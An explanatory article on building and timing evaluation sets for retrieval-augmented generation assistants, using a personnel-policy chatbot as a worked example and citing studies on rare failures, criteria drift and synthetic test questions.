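# Building an evaluation set before a retrieval-augmented generation system, and measuring the system's rare failures

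## What is being tested, and why a one-in-a-hundred failure matters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for having a language model answer questions from a chosen collection of documents, called the corpus. A RAG system searches the corpus for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages. Researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2020 (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Organisations like it because they can replace a document without retraining a model and can show readers which page an answer came from. Universities, employers and city governments have all used assistants that answer questions from their own rules and guidance.

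Teams usually measure how often the answers are wrong with an evaluation set, a fixed list of questions, each with the material a marker needs to judge an answer. Many teams write one before or while they build the system. Even a short list will expose frequent faults, but a test of ordinary size may not contain a single example of a fault that occurs once in a hundred answers.

### An assistant for personnel policies

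Suppose an employer sets up an assistant, as some real employers have, to answer staff questions from 300 personnel-policy documents on leave, expenses, notice periods and so on. Employees send it 20,000 questions a month. A "bad answer" here is one that promises an entitlement the documents do not give. The personnel department worries most about these because an employee may book the leave or spend the money before anyone notices. It wants fewer than 1 answer in 100 to be bad.

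If exactly 1% of its answers contain a false promise, the assistant makes 200 false promises to employees a month. A tester who tries 30 typical questions before launch still has about a 74% chance of seeing none, because each answer has a 99% chance of containing none, and 0.99^30 is about 0.74.

### From document to answer

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into indexing and querying. Indexing usually happens before anyone asks a question. The software cuts each document into passages, called chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database stores each chunk with its numbers.

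During querying, some systems first have a language model rewrite the question, so that a follow-up such as "and for part-timers?" includes the context it depends on. The software converts the question into the same kind of numbers as the passages and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest, up to a set limit. Another model, the reranker, may then compare each of these passages with the question and reorder them by relevance. The top few go to the language model, which writes the answer.

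An employee who joined five months ago might ask about paid parental leave, which their employer grants after twelve months' service. To answer correctly, the system needs the leave policy in its corpus. When the software splits the document, the sentence with the twelve-month condition has to stay with the entitlement it limits. The passage then has to rank high enough to reach the model, and the model has to apply the condition to an employee with only five months' service.

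### Where it goes wrong

The collection may not contain the passage needed to answer a question. Ideally the assistant then declines to answer, but Barnett and colleagues warn that it may answer anyway if the question is close to the collection's subject. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, saw this in a system built on 947 documents about AI policy. When they asked about policies too recent for the collection, the search often returned related but outdated documents, and the model could then give a confident but wrong answer based on them. The model also sometimes attributed one country's rules to another, because the texts share so much wording. An employer's assistant could make either mistake if its collection still includes last year's leave policy or has a separate policy for a foreign subsidiary.

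In other cases the passage exists and the search misses it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The software had cut the name from the passage with the answer, which referred to the Philippines only as "the country", and the search gave it a low score. The same kind of cut could do more damage in a personnel policy. If "after twelve months' service" ends one passage and the list of benefits starts the next, the benefits seem to apply to everybody.

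The model may also have the right passage but misread it, attaching one person's facts to another or getting a sum or a sequence wrong. One answer in Leung and colleagues' collection placed a company's December 2021 board change "earlier" than a rival's in October 2021.

The share of errors caused by each stage is less certain than the published percentages make it look. Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine through a pipeline like the one described above, and a language model marked 832 of the answers wrong. An automatic classifier then assigned each error to a stage. People checked a subset, confirmed 377 errors and assigned a stage to each by hand. The classifier agreed with them only 57.8% of the time.

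| Stage at fault | Classifier (832 errors) | People (377 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting documents into passages | 28.7% | 20.4% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 42.7% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Writing the answer | 32.7% | 24.7% |

By the human count, about three-quarters of the errors began before the model started writing. This fits the drop in wrong answers from 832 to 534 when Leung and colleagues changed how they split the documents and passed more passages to the model. The proportions will differ with other documents and stronger models, but a team that looks only for invented facts will miss many errors.

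Better search does not guarantee better answers. When Mathur and colleagues trained their search component on policy questions, its score for placing a relevant passage near the top rose from 0.64 to between 0.73 and 0.75, but answer accuracy with the same language model fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. With 300 questions, a drop that small could be chance, and the language model was small by current standards, but the improved search produced no visible gain in the answers. Employees read and act on the answers, so an evaluation set has to mark those, whatever else it measures.

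### What an evaluation item contains

Each item in an evaluation set has three parts: a question, the source passages that answer it, and a marking rule. An item for the parental-leave case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | I joined five months ago. Can I take paid parental leave now? |
| Source passages | Parental-leave policy, page 3, paragraph on length of service |
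| Marking rule | Acceptable if the answer states that paid leave starts after twelve months' service. Bad if it tells the employee that paid leave is available now. |

With the source passages, a marker can check an answer without searching 300 documents, and an engineer can see whether the system found the right text. Some items should have no source passage, because employees will ask things the policies do not cover. The rule for these items is that the assistant should decline or refer the employee to someone who knows.

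Published sets follow much the same pattern. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for university students and a test of 43 items, each with a human-written reference answer. The items include ten on deferred exams, fifteen that cut across policies, and eight that are hostile or out of scope. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, includes questions, reference answers and marking instructions. It identifies each source passage by document, passage number and page, and adds a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash is worth copying for personnel policies because they change. If somebody edits a passage, its hash no longer matches, and the team knows to check the item again.

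This differs from a public benchmark, a shared set of questions that researchers use to compare many systems. A benchmark can help a team choose a language model, but it reveals little about whether an assistant will misstate this employer's leave rules, since neither the documents nor the questions are the employer's. Benchmarks also tend to be tidier than office files. Leung and colleagues object that many of them use multiple-choice questions or ask for short facts. When they ran their own system on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, their classifier found no errors from badly cut passages, because people had already trimmed the texts into self-contained paragraphs. A team that relied on that benchmark would have had no warning of a fault that accounted for a fifth or more of the errors on the other collection.

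A use-case evaluation set starts from the organisation instead. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes the case of a rail operator with 1,000 employees that uses AI to rank job applicants. The evaluators map the hiring process, interview personnel staff, and fit the test to what they learn. Evaluators of the personnel-policy assistant need to do the same groundwork to learn who asks it questions, what they ask about, and what they do with the answers.

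### A failure rate belongs to a system and its questions

The failure rate is the share of bad answers over a stated population of questions. The population is easy to leave out, but the rate means very little without it.

Suppose 5% of the employees' questions concern parental leave, and 12% of the answers to those are bad, compared with 0.4% of the answers to everything else. The overall rate of bad answers is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.4%, or 0.98%, which just meets the target. If the employer then announces a new leave scheme and parental leave grows to 15% of the questions, the overall rate rises to 2.14%, even though the software hasn't changed. That is about 430 false promises a month, up from 196.

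An employee assistant at Amazon shows the same dependence. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how it handled questions about personnel matters, IT and expenses. They counted goals, meaning single things an employee wanted to find out or get done, and treated a goal as failed if any reply along the way was faulty. Of 1,915 goals, 427 (22.3%) failed, most often because retrieval failed. Among goals that took more than one exchange, 34% failed. Because the researchers deliberately oversampled long conversations, 22.3% is probably higher than the failure rate across all the assistant's use. It also includes refusals and system errors, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant makes false promises. The study may undercount those, because language models did most of the marking and, as Piskala and colleagues caution, they can miss fluent but false answers.

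Chance also affects the result on a single question, because a language model can answer it differently each time. Bell and Fonseca (2024), in *Output Scouting*, asked a small open model 1,000 times whether to ignore a court summons. Six answers were what they call catastrophic, such as telling the user there was no obligation to comply. The model would almost certainly pass if it were tested on this question only once.

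Barnett and colleagues conclude from their own projects that validating a RAG system is feasible only once it is in operation. They have a point about the failure rate, because until employees start using the system, we can only guess what mix of questions they will ask, and any rate measured on that mix is partly a guess too. But they go too far if they mean that earlier testing is pointless, since a missing policy or a badly cut table is just as visible before launch.

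### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In the autumn of 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used more than 2,000 official web pages to tell business owners about city rules. The following March, the news outlet The Markup published the results of its own tests in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The chatbot wrongly said that employers could take workers' tips, restaurants could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. One reporter did get the correct answer about vouchers, but ten of the outlet's staff then asked the same question and all got the wrong answer.

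The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised fixes, and the site began warning users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). But when a reporter asked, the chatbot still recommended itself for professional business advice.

This case should not be classed as a rare failure. The reporters' tests cannot give a failure rate, because the reporters asked about matters on which a wrong answer would do harm, and nobody knows what share of the traffic such questions made up. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives measured figures. The technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, basing its calculation on the number of prompts recorded. The auditors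 divided by the number of questions asked and found accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025, so 7 to 15 questions in every hundred did not get an answer that the city itself classed as accurate. Those figures cover inaccuracy in general, so the rate of unlawful advice remains unknown. The auditors also tested the chatbot and got conflicting responses to identical questions, but they cautioned that these results could not be generalized to the whole population.

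In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

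## Deciding what to write before the system exists

People who know the subject can write test questions and correct answers before the system exists. Months before New York's chatbot launched, anyone who knew the city's rules could have written down one of the questions it later got wrong, whether a landlord may turn away a tenant with a housing voucher, along with the correct answer. An employer can do the same with its leave policy. It is harder to decide how much else to write in advance, because a marking scheme written before anyone has seen the system's answers may miss the faults the system turns out to have.

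Practitioners disagree about whether to write the tests before the system. Writing them first is called "eval-driven development" ("eval" is short for evaluation), after test-driven development, in which programmers write a test, watch it fail and then write just enough code to pass it. In Manning's *Nothing happens until someone writes an eval*, a book chapter on RAG systems, readers write the tests, run them and see them fail before they build any of the chatbot.

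### The case for an early start

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, January 2026) gives the fullest argument for starting early. It covers agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, but most of the reasoning applies equally to an assistant that answers questions.

At the start of a project, the team has a list of things the product should do, and each is easy to turn into a test. For example, "Tell employees about length-of-service conditions" becomes a question from someone who joined five months ago. Anthropic warns that a team that waits has to work out what success means from a system already in use. By then people are used to what the system does, so if the assistant has answered every leave question with a four-paragraph summary since launch, it is hard to find out whether anyone wanted that.

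Writing tests also reveals disagreements. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about what should happen in unusual cases. Suppose the specification tells the assistant to answer only from current policy, and an employee asks about a bonus scheme that closed last month with some payments still due. One engineer expects the assistant to decline, while the other expects it to explain the old scheme and give the closing date. They may not discover this until they have to agree on how to mark the answer.

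Sometimes a team doesn't agree on what it is testing. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 19 people who build products on language models. One had called a meeting about evaluation and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something very different. The team settled on "groundedness", whether the documents support the answer, largely because the product managers could understand it.

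Anthropic suggests writing 20 to 50 simple tests, although many teams put the work off because they think they need hundreds. Its reasoning is that early changes usually have large effects, which a small set is enough to show. If engineers repair the way the software splits tables, and correct answers rise from 22 out of 40 to 33, they don't need a bigger sample to know that the repair helped. But a small set can easily miss rare failures. An assistant that gives a bad answer 2% of the time has about a 45% chance of getting through 40 questions without one. At 1%, the chance is about 67%, so a run with no bad answers is weak evidence for either rate.

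Anthropic recommends drawing those 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, which is hard for a team that has no system running yet. It suggests starting with what the developers already check by hand, then using bug reports and support requests after launch. An employer without an assistant can draw only on people's mistakes, such as leave questions that managers answered wrongly and the personnel department had to correct. These are worth having, but they won't include mistakes that only software makes.

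Not all the products that Anthropic describes began with evals. Claude Code, its own programming agent, started with quick changes based on comments from employees and outside users. Anthropic added evals later, first for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, already had many users when it began building evals, which took three months. Anthropic still recommends writing evals for planned abilities before an agent has them. Its examples suggest that a team can recover from a late start, although a company's list of successes leaves out the teams that didn't recover.

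### The case for waiting

In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to the question of whether to practise eval-driven development. Husain, a consultant, and Shankar, a computer scientist, have taught evaluation to more than 700 engineers and product managers. They argue that ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways, but a language model can fail in so many ways that a team cannot foresee which will matter. Tests for imagined errors take time and may measure something unrelated to quality.

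Husain and Shankar recommend doing error analysis before deciding which checks to automate. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 100 records of the system at work and writes a free-form note on the first thing wrong in each. That person then groups and counts the notes, and keeps reading until new records show no new kinds of failure. In their own projects, Husain and Shankar have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, most of it on understanding failures.

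The personnel department's engineers might expect the assistant to invent policies and spend two weeks building a detector for invented ones. A day of reading its answers might show that it mostly quotes real policies that apply to a different country, as the system that Mathur and colleagues tested sometimes did.

Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as "never mention competitors". An early check may be acceptable for these. The separate web page for the question, *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025), gives the same answer and includes the exception in its opening summary. The question also appears in their longer and more recent list, *AI Evals*. In an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, they treat good evals as living requirements documents.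 Anthropic's view is similar, but Husain and Shankar would write the document after reading some outputs.

The evidence on both sides comes mostly from experience. Husain and Shankar, who sell a course on the subject, call their answers sharp opinions that hold in most cases. Neither they nor Anthropic reports a comparison between teams that wrote their tests first and teams that waited.

### Criteria drift

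Research led by Shankar gives some support to the advice to wait. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners with experience building products on language models created automated checks for a model's output. For each of 100 tweets, the model had picked out up to three well-known people or things and written a sentence about each, without hashtags. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria from the model's instructions, has the user mark outputs good or bad, and selects the automated checks that agree best with those marks. They had up to 40 minutes and talked through their thinking as they worked.

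Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output that included a name that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Others could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

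Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to mark outputs, but they discover those criteria by marking. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely beforehand. They doubt that a longer session would have prevented the drift, because participants were adjusting to the particular outputs they saw.

That does not justify waiting for the system before writing any criteria. Eight of the nine participants were pleased that EvalGen's suggestions, which came from the written instructions, reflected the criteria they wanted, so much of the marking scheme existed before anyone had marked anything. The study was also small and short, and it ended before deployment. Its participants were developers marking tweets, with no professional rules to apply.

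In the proper-noun example, the two participants relaxed their standard to match the model's output. That may be sensible for tweets, but if a personnel department began to tolerate small false promises because the assistant kept making them, it would be lowering its standard to accommodate a fault.

### What experts can write without seeing an answer

A later experiment included people who did have professional rules. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. For each of three tasks, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then saw three model-written answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising and adding to their criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

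Criteria drifted again after the dietitians read answers. They had already set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and listed diets the model should not recommend, but they had neglected presentation. They averaged no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before reading answers and 4.2 afterwards, while criteria about dietary information fell from an average of 5.0 to 4.2. Reading answers also exposed some gaps in substance. For example, one dietitian added paleo diets and carb cycling to the forbidden list after an answer recommended them.

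Szymanski and colleagues also noticed that everyone's later criteria tended to converge on features of the answers they had just read. They compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. The problem was worst with the language models, which turned whatever an answer contained into a requirement and omitted what was missing. The researchers therefore recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review some outputs if the budget allows. They have not tried this procedure on a live product or tested whether it makes marking more reliable.

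In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), researchers also drew new criteria from pairs of model outputs during training, adding items such as demands for evidence and guards against padded answers to the human-written lists. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that the evaluation tooling has to be in place before anyone starts on functionality, but another interviewee said she did not know what good looked like before release. Twelve of the 19 interviewees began with informal checks, trying things out and going by feel. Yet *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) complains that many evaluation tools still have users specify the criteria at the outset.

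### Ng's two loops

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes a middle course in his letter *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (The Batch newsletter, April 2025). He says teams judge outputs by eye for too long because they think of automated evaluation as a massive investment, with 100 or 1,000 examples and carefully validated metrics, and so keep putting it off. He suggests starting with perhaps five examples and a crude measure. If a customer-service agent has to issue a refund and write a suitable message, the first version of the evaluation can check only the refund.

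The team then works in two parallel loops. In one, it improves the system using automated scores and human judgement. In the other, it improves the evaluation so that the automated scores match human judgement more closely.

Ng also gives a test for the evaluation itself. If a skilled person finds version A of the system significantly better than version B, the evaluation should score A significantly higher. If the two perform about equally well, their scores should be close. When the scores break either condition, the evaluation is wrong and the team should change it. Suppose version B of the personnel assistant gives fuller answers than A but leaves out the service condition on parental leave, and a personnel specialist prefers A. A scoring rule that rewards answers for covering many points of the policy will favour B, so the team should fix the rule before using it to choose a version.

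Ng's test works for differences that a person can see. If A makes a false promise in 1 answer out of 100 and B in 2, a specialist who reads 40 answers from each will often call them equal. An evaluation that also scores them equal passes the test, even though B makes 200 more false promises than A at 20,000 questions a month. Ng also suggests that teams drop examples that are too easy. An item that every version passes doesn't help a team choose between them, but if it concerns parental leave it is worth keeping, because a later change may cause the system to fail it.

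### What to write first and what to leave

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Husain and Shankar object to writing evaluators first, meaning the checks that decide whether an answer passes. But to test retrieval, they advise extracting facts from documents in the corpus and generating questions that those facts answer, which doesn't require a working assistant. Anthropic does not take scores at face value until someone has read a sample of the transcripts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* gives an order of work that both could accept, in which a team gathers the questions, runs them, studies the errors by hand and then automates the checks.

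Questions can come first because they depend on employees and their circumstances. A new parent wants to know the same thing whichever model answers.

Source passages depend only on the policies. Looking for them can reveal faults in the policies that no software will fix, such as a common question that no passage answers or two passages that conflict. The item writer should record each passage by document and paragraph, because engineers will change how the software splits the text and a reference to "chunk 212" will soon point to something else.

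The team can also write down known prohibitions before the system exists. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees starts from the things that must not happen, turns them into requirements, and ties every test to a requirement, so that a failed test shows which requirement was not met. The personnel department already has its first prohibition, the ban on false promises. Breaches of it are harder to detect than a competitor's name, which a few lines of code can find. A false promise may read "you should be fine to book it", and the team will need real answers to learn what such promises look like. It should therefore write the prohibition now and build the detector once it has those answers.

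A quality rubric, the list of features that make one acceptable answer better than another, should start as a draft. Specialists can say beforehand which facts an answer needs, but they can leave length, tone and layout until they have seen some answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics favour surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated constraints, including safety limits, so having a language model write the whole rubric is a poor way to avoid the wait.

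Even marking rules about facts can fail when applied to real answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the marking rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95%.

Failure categories have to wait until the system exists, because they name what actually goes wrong. Judges, the language models that mark answers in place of people, should wait longest. Husain and Shankar say a judge requires more than 100 labelled examples plus weekly maintenance, and the examples have to be real answers. A carefully written instruction is no substitute, because reading it doesn't show whether the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 medical conversations that kept each question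 and answer the same but reversed the marking criterion. A judge that applied the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of the pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been clumsy, though the researchers reviewed them by hand.

### Eight weeks for the personnel-policy assistant

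The schedule below assumes a small engineering team and two personnel specialists who can each spare a day or two a week. Its two columns correspond to Ng's two loops. A rough version of the assistant is ready by the end of week 2, because the specialists cannot do much more until they have answers to read.

| Week | Work on the evaluation | Work on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what the assistant must never say. Both specialists answer the same 15 awkward questions separately, then compare. | Collect the 300 documents; remove duplicates and expired versions. |
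| 2 | Write 40 items with questions, source passages and draft marking rules. A colleague outside the project starts a held-out set that the developers never see. | Assemble a rough version from standard parts. |
| 3 | One specialist reads all 40 answers and makes notes. | Repair gross faults, such as missing documents and badly cut tables. |
| 4 | Run 60 more questions and read the answers. Sort the notes on all 100 into failure categories and count them. | Work on the category that does most harm. |
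| 5 | Revise the marking rules and re-mark the earlier answers. | Add simple code checks, such as whether each answer links to a current policy. |
| 6 | Mark at least 100 further answers, including some from weaker versions, to test a judge against. | Continue repairs; keep every old version. |
| 7 | Compare the judge's marks with the specialists'. Apply Ng's test to two versions. | Choose a candidate for release. |
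| 8 | Fix the rules, then mark the candidate's answers to the held-out set. | Make no changes while marking is under way. |

Reading the 100 answers from weeks 3 and 4 takes five hours at three minutes each. One specialist should make the final decision on marks, as Husain and Shankar advise for most companies, and the other should catch misreadings of policy.

Re-marking the earlier answers in week 5 is easy to skip, but if the specialists tighten a rule and apply it only to new answers, the assistant will seem to have got worse when only the marking has changed. As their standards drift, the specialists can revise the rules on length and tone whenever they like. They can also add prohibitions, as the dietitian did, but they should need the head of personnel's written agreement to relax one.

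The head of personnel should also decide in week 1 what would delay the launch. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described the usual response to problems found late: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Another had asked coworkers whether they would withdraw the product if its scores were bad, and nobody answered.

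## Collecting questions before there are users

The personnel team needs 40 questions by week 2 and 60 more by week 4, before any employee outside the project has used the assistant. Many already exist, because employees have spent years asking the personnel department and their managers, and searching the intranet. An authentic question is one that somebody wrote because they needed the answer. A synthetic question is one that a language model wrote, usually from a document in the corpus.

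Synthetic questions usually make a system look better than it is, because they differ from the questions people ask. A team in a hurry may still use nothing else, since synthetic questions cost almost nothing.

### Questions people have already asked

Old emails and support tickets are the best place to start. They hold questions in employees' own words, often with a specialist's reply. For *WixQA*, Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025) took 200 real questions from the support channels of the website builder Wix and had support staff write answers from its help centre. For 27% of the questions, the answer drew on more than one help article, so a system that fetches a single passage may miss part of the answer.

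People tend to write to a personnel department when they have failed to find the answer themselves, so tickets under-represent easy questions. Tickets may also lack questions that employees would rather not ask a colleague, such as whether a manager will see the reason for sick leave. They also contain names, diagnoses and salaries, which somebody has to remove. Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025), in *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, used a language model to find and replace such details in test documents. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for most types of detail, so a person should still read every ticket before the developers do.

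Cleaning can remove questions that a team should test. Cohen and colleagues made another set of 200 questions by having a language model condense customers' conversations with a support chatbot. They then filtered out requests for a human agent, ambiguous questions, and questions that the help centre could not answer. A new assistant will receive all of these, and a team that deletes them from its tickets will not find out how the assistant handles them.

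Intranet search logs cover people who never write to anyone, and they usually have enough entries to show which subjects come up most. But an entry such as "parental leave" could come from a father wondering about pay or a manager wondering about cover. Somebody has to guess the question behind it, which makes the resulting question less authentic.

Logs from an earlier chatbot are better, if the organisation has them. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel assistant at the software company SAP. The team had about 41,000 real questions from earlier versions of the assistant and about 48,000 that experts had prepared from company policies. The ten most frequent questions included how to change an approver, where to see how much leave is left, how to view a payslip, and whether maternity leave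 is paid. Several of these call for directions to another system rather than a paragraph of policy.

The SAP records also included each employee's region, company and employment status, because the corpus contained many near-identical articles for different countries and roles. The personnel team should record the same details, because the correct answer to a question like "Am I paid during maternity leave?" depends on who is asking.

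The specialists who currently answer questions know which ones recur and which misunderstandings cause them. But they are likely to remember the difficult and recent cases best, and when they write questions from memory they may use the language of the policy. Questions that experts write to order can also be repetitive. In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) examined 2,019 questions that biomedical experts had written about coronavirus research. One in six opened with one of three grammatical patterns, such as "What is the structure of". Filice and colleagues point out that these experts were volunteers filling a dataset and did not need the answers. It is better to ask the specialists to forward the last ten emails they received than to ask them to write ten questions.

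A survey reaches employees who have never contacted the department. It should ask for the last thing they needed to know about their employment, in the words they would type, because asking "What would you ask a chatbot?" leads people to make questions up. People will still forget things, and their answers depend on the season, so a survey in March will miss the December questions about carrying over leave.

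Once a rough version of the assistant exists, a small pilot produces real questions from people using it. The British government ran two large public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers from official guidance, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). People also type greetings and requests for advice, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a component that separates these from questions the guidance can answer. Thirty colleagues using the personnel assistant in week 3 would supply similar material, although people who know they are testing a system may spend their time trying to make it fail.

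### Generating questions from documents

The usual way to generate questions is to start from the corpus. In *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025), software picks passages at random. A language model acting as a user writes a question that the passage answers, and another acting as a subject expert writes the answer. Automatic checks then test whether the passage is enough to answer the question, whether the answer keeps to the passage, and whether it addresses the question. The software discards any item that fails a check.

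This gives the team a question, a reference answer and a source passage at once. But random sampling favours the corpus's most common topics. If the employer has forty documents on expenses and one on bereavement leave, the set will be mostly about expenses. Driouich and colleagues deal with this by grouping passages with similar meanings, then sampling from every group.

A harder problem to fix is that every question has an answer, the answer is in one passage, and the question often uses the passage's words. Cohen and colleagues saw the effect at Wix, where they also had GPT-4o write one question from each of the 6,221 articles in the help centre. Two experts checked 250 of these items and found over 90% correct and relevant. But the search found the information needed to answer these questions much more easily. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' score for how much of the necessary information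 the search found, where 1 is all of it.

| | Real customer questions | Condensed from chats | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 6,221 |
| Answer needs several articles | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| Keyword search | 0.72–0.73 | 0.55 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Search by meaning | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.96–0.97 |

Search by meaning found noticeably more than keyword search on real questions, but the two almost tied on synthetic ones, because a question that repeats an article's own words is easy for keyword search. An engineer with only the synthetic set would conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

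### Generating questions from combinations of traits

The other method starts from the people who will ask the questions. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, warn that a model simply told to write test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. They recommend choosing a few dimensions, or ways in which questions differ, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A model then proposes more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each one into a question, because using a single prompt for both steps makes the phrasing repetitive.

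*Generate Synthetic Data*, a set of instructions for coding agents that Husain publishes under the name hamelsmu, suggests starting with three dimensions and choosing them according to where the system is likely to fail. For the personnel assistant the feared failure is a false promise, and that is most likely when a policy has a condition the employee doesn't meet. The dimensions might therefore be:

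- the subject: parental leave, sick pay, expenses, notice, or working from abroad;
- the employee's situation: five months' service, part-time, on a fixed-term contract, or employed by a foreign subsidiary;
- the form of the question: bare keywords, a plain question, a request for permission, or a question that takes the entitlement for granted.

These give 5 × 4 × 4, or 80, combinations. The two specialists write 20 of them by hand, choosing cases they have met or worry about. Because there are only 80, software can list the rest, and a model can remove any that make no sense. Husain and Shankar suggest this when most combinations are possible. When there are more dimensions and many combinations would be absurd, they suggest having the model propose plausible ones directly, though it tends to miss rare cases.

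For each combination, the team gives the model the three traits, a short description of the assistant, and one handwritten question as a guide to tone. The results might look like this.

| Subject | Situation | Form | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | Five months' service | Takes it for granted | baby due in march, which form do I send in to get my paid leave? |
| Sick pay | Part-time | Keywords | sick pay part time |
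| Notice | Fixed-term contract | Plain question | My contract runs out in June. Do I still have to give notice? |
| Expenses | Foreign subsidiary | Permission | I'm in the Lisbon office, ok to book business class for the client visit? |
| Working from abroad | Five months' service | Takes it for granted | who do I tell about my two weeks working from Spain |

The question about the baby is a good test because the obvious helpful answer, the name of the form, implies that the employee qualifies for leave. A question generated from the parental-leave policy would more likely be about how long an employee must serve before qualifying, which reveals that there is a service requirement.

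A specialist throws out any question that no employee would write. Somebody then has to find the source passages for the rest, because this method doesn't supply them. This is the most time-consuming step, at a few minutes per question. Sometimes the search turns up nothing, which gives the team an unanswerable question that an employee might well ask.

Husain and Shankar say that a team cannot use synthetic questions to estimate how common a failure will be in use. In their longer list of answers, they also distrust synthetic questions for specialised documents, high-stakes fields such as law and medicine, and groups whom a model may misrepresent. Personnel policy is close to all three. A model can easily imitate an office worker asking about expenses, but it may do worse with a night-shift cleaner writing in a second language, and the specialists may not notice.

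### Controlling the mix with DataMorgana

Filice and colleagues built a tool, DataMorgana, that combines the two methods. The team lists categories of users and questions in a configuration file, describes each in ordinary language, and gives each a probability. The standard question categories cover four matters:

- whether the question asks for a fact or an explanation;
- whether the user begins with something about themselves;
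- whether it is a sentence or a search query, short or long;
- whether its wording is close to the document's or far from it.

For each item, the software picks a random document and draws one category of each sort according to the probabilities. It puts the category descriptions and the document into a prompt, and a model writes three candidate questions with answers. The software discards candidates that don't follow the instructions or that stray from the document, and keeps one of the rest. An employer that expects a third of its users to type bare keywords can set that share directly. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a 2025 competition for RAG systems whose organisers generated their test set this way, using seven ways of categorising questions and four types of user, from novice to journalist.

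The categories make the questions more varied. When Filice and colleagues generated 2,019 questions about coronavirus research with an unchanging prompt, the questions opened in 573 grammatical patterns. With DataMorgana, they opened in 1,248. Most of the improvement came from the question categories, and the user categories added little.

But generated questions can be varied without being realistic. In a second test, on Wikipedia, DataMorgana's questions varied more in wording than those from real users, but less in meaning. Of the users' questions, 36% shared a run of four words with another question, compared with 14% of DataMorgana's. The users' questions were also less similar to each other in meaning, on average.

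Someone also has to supply the probabilities. If the personnel team sets the share of questions about parental leave to 5% in DataMorgana, about 5% of the generated questions will concern it, even if employees would ask about it more or less often.

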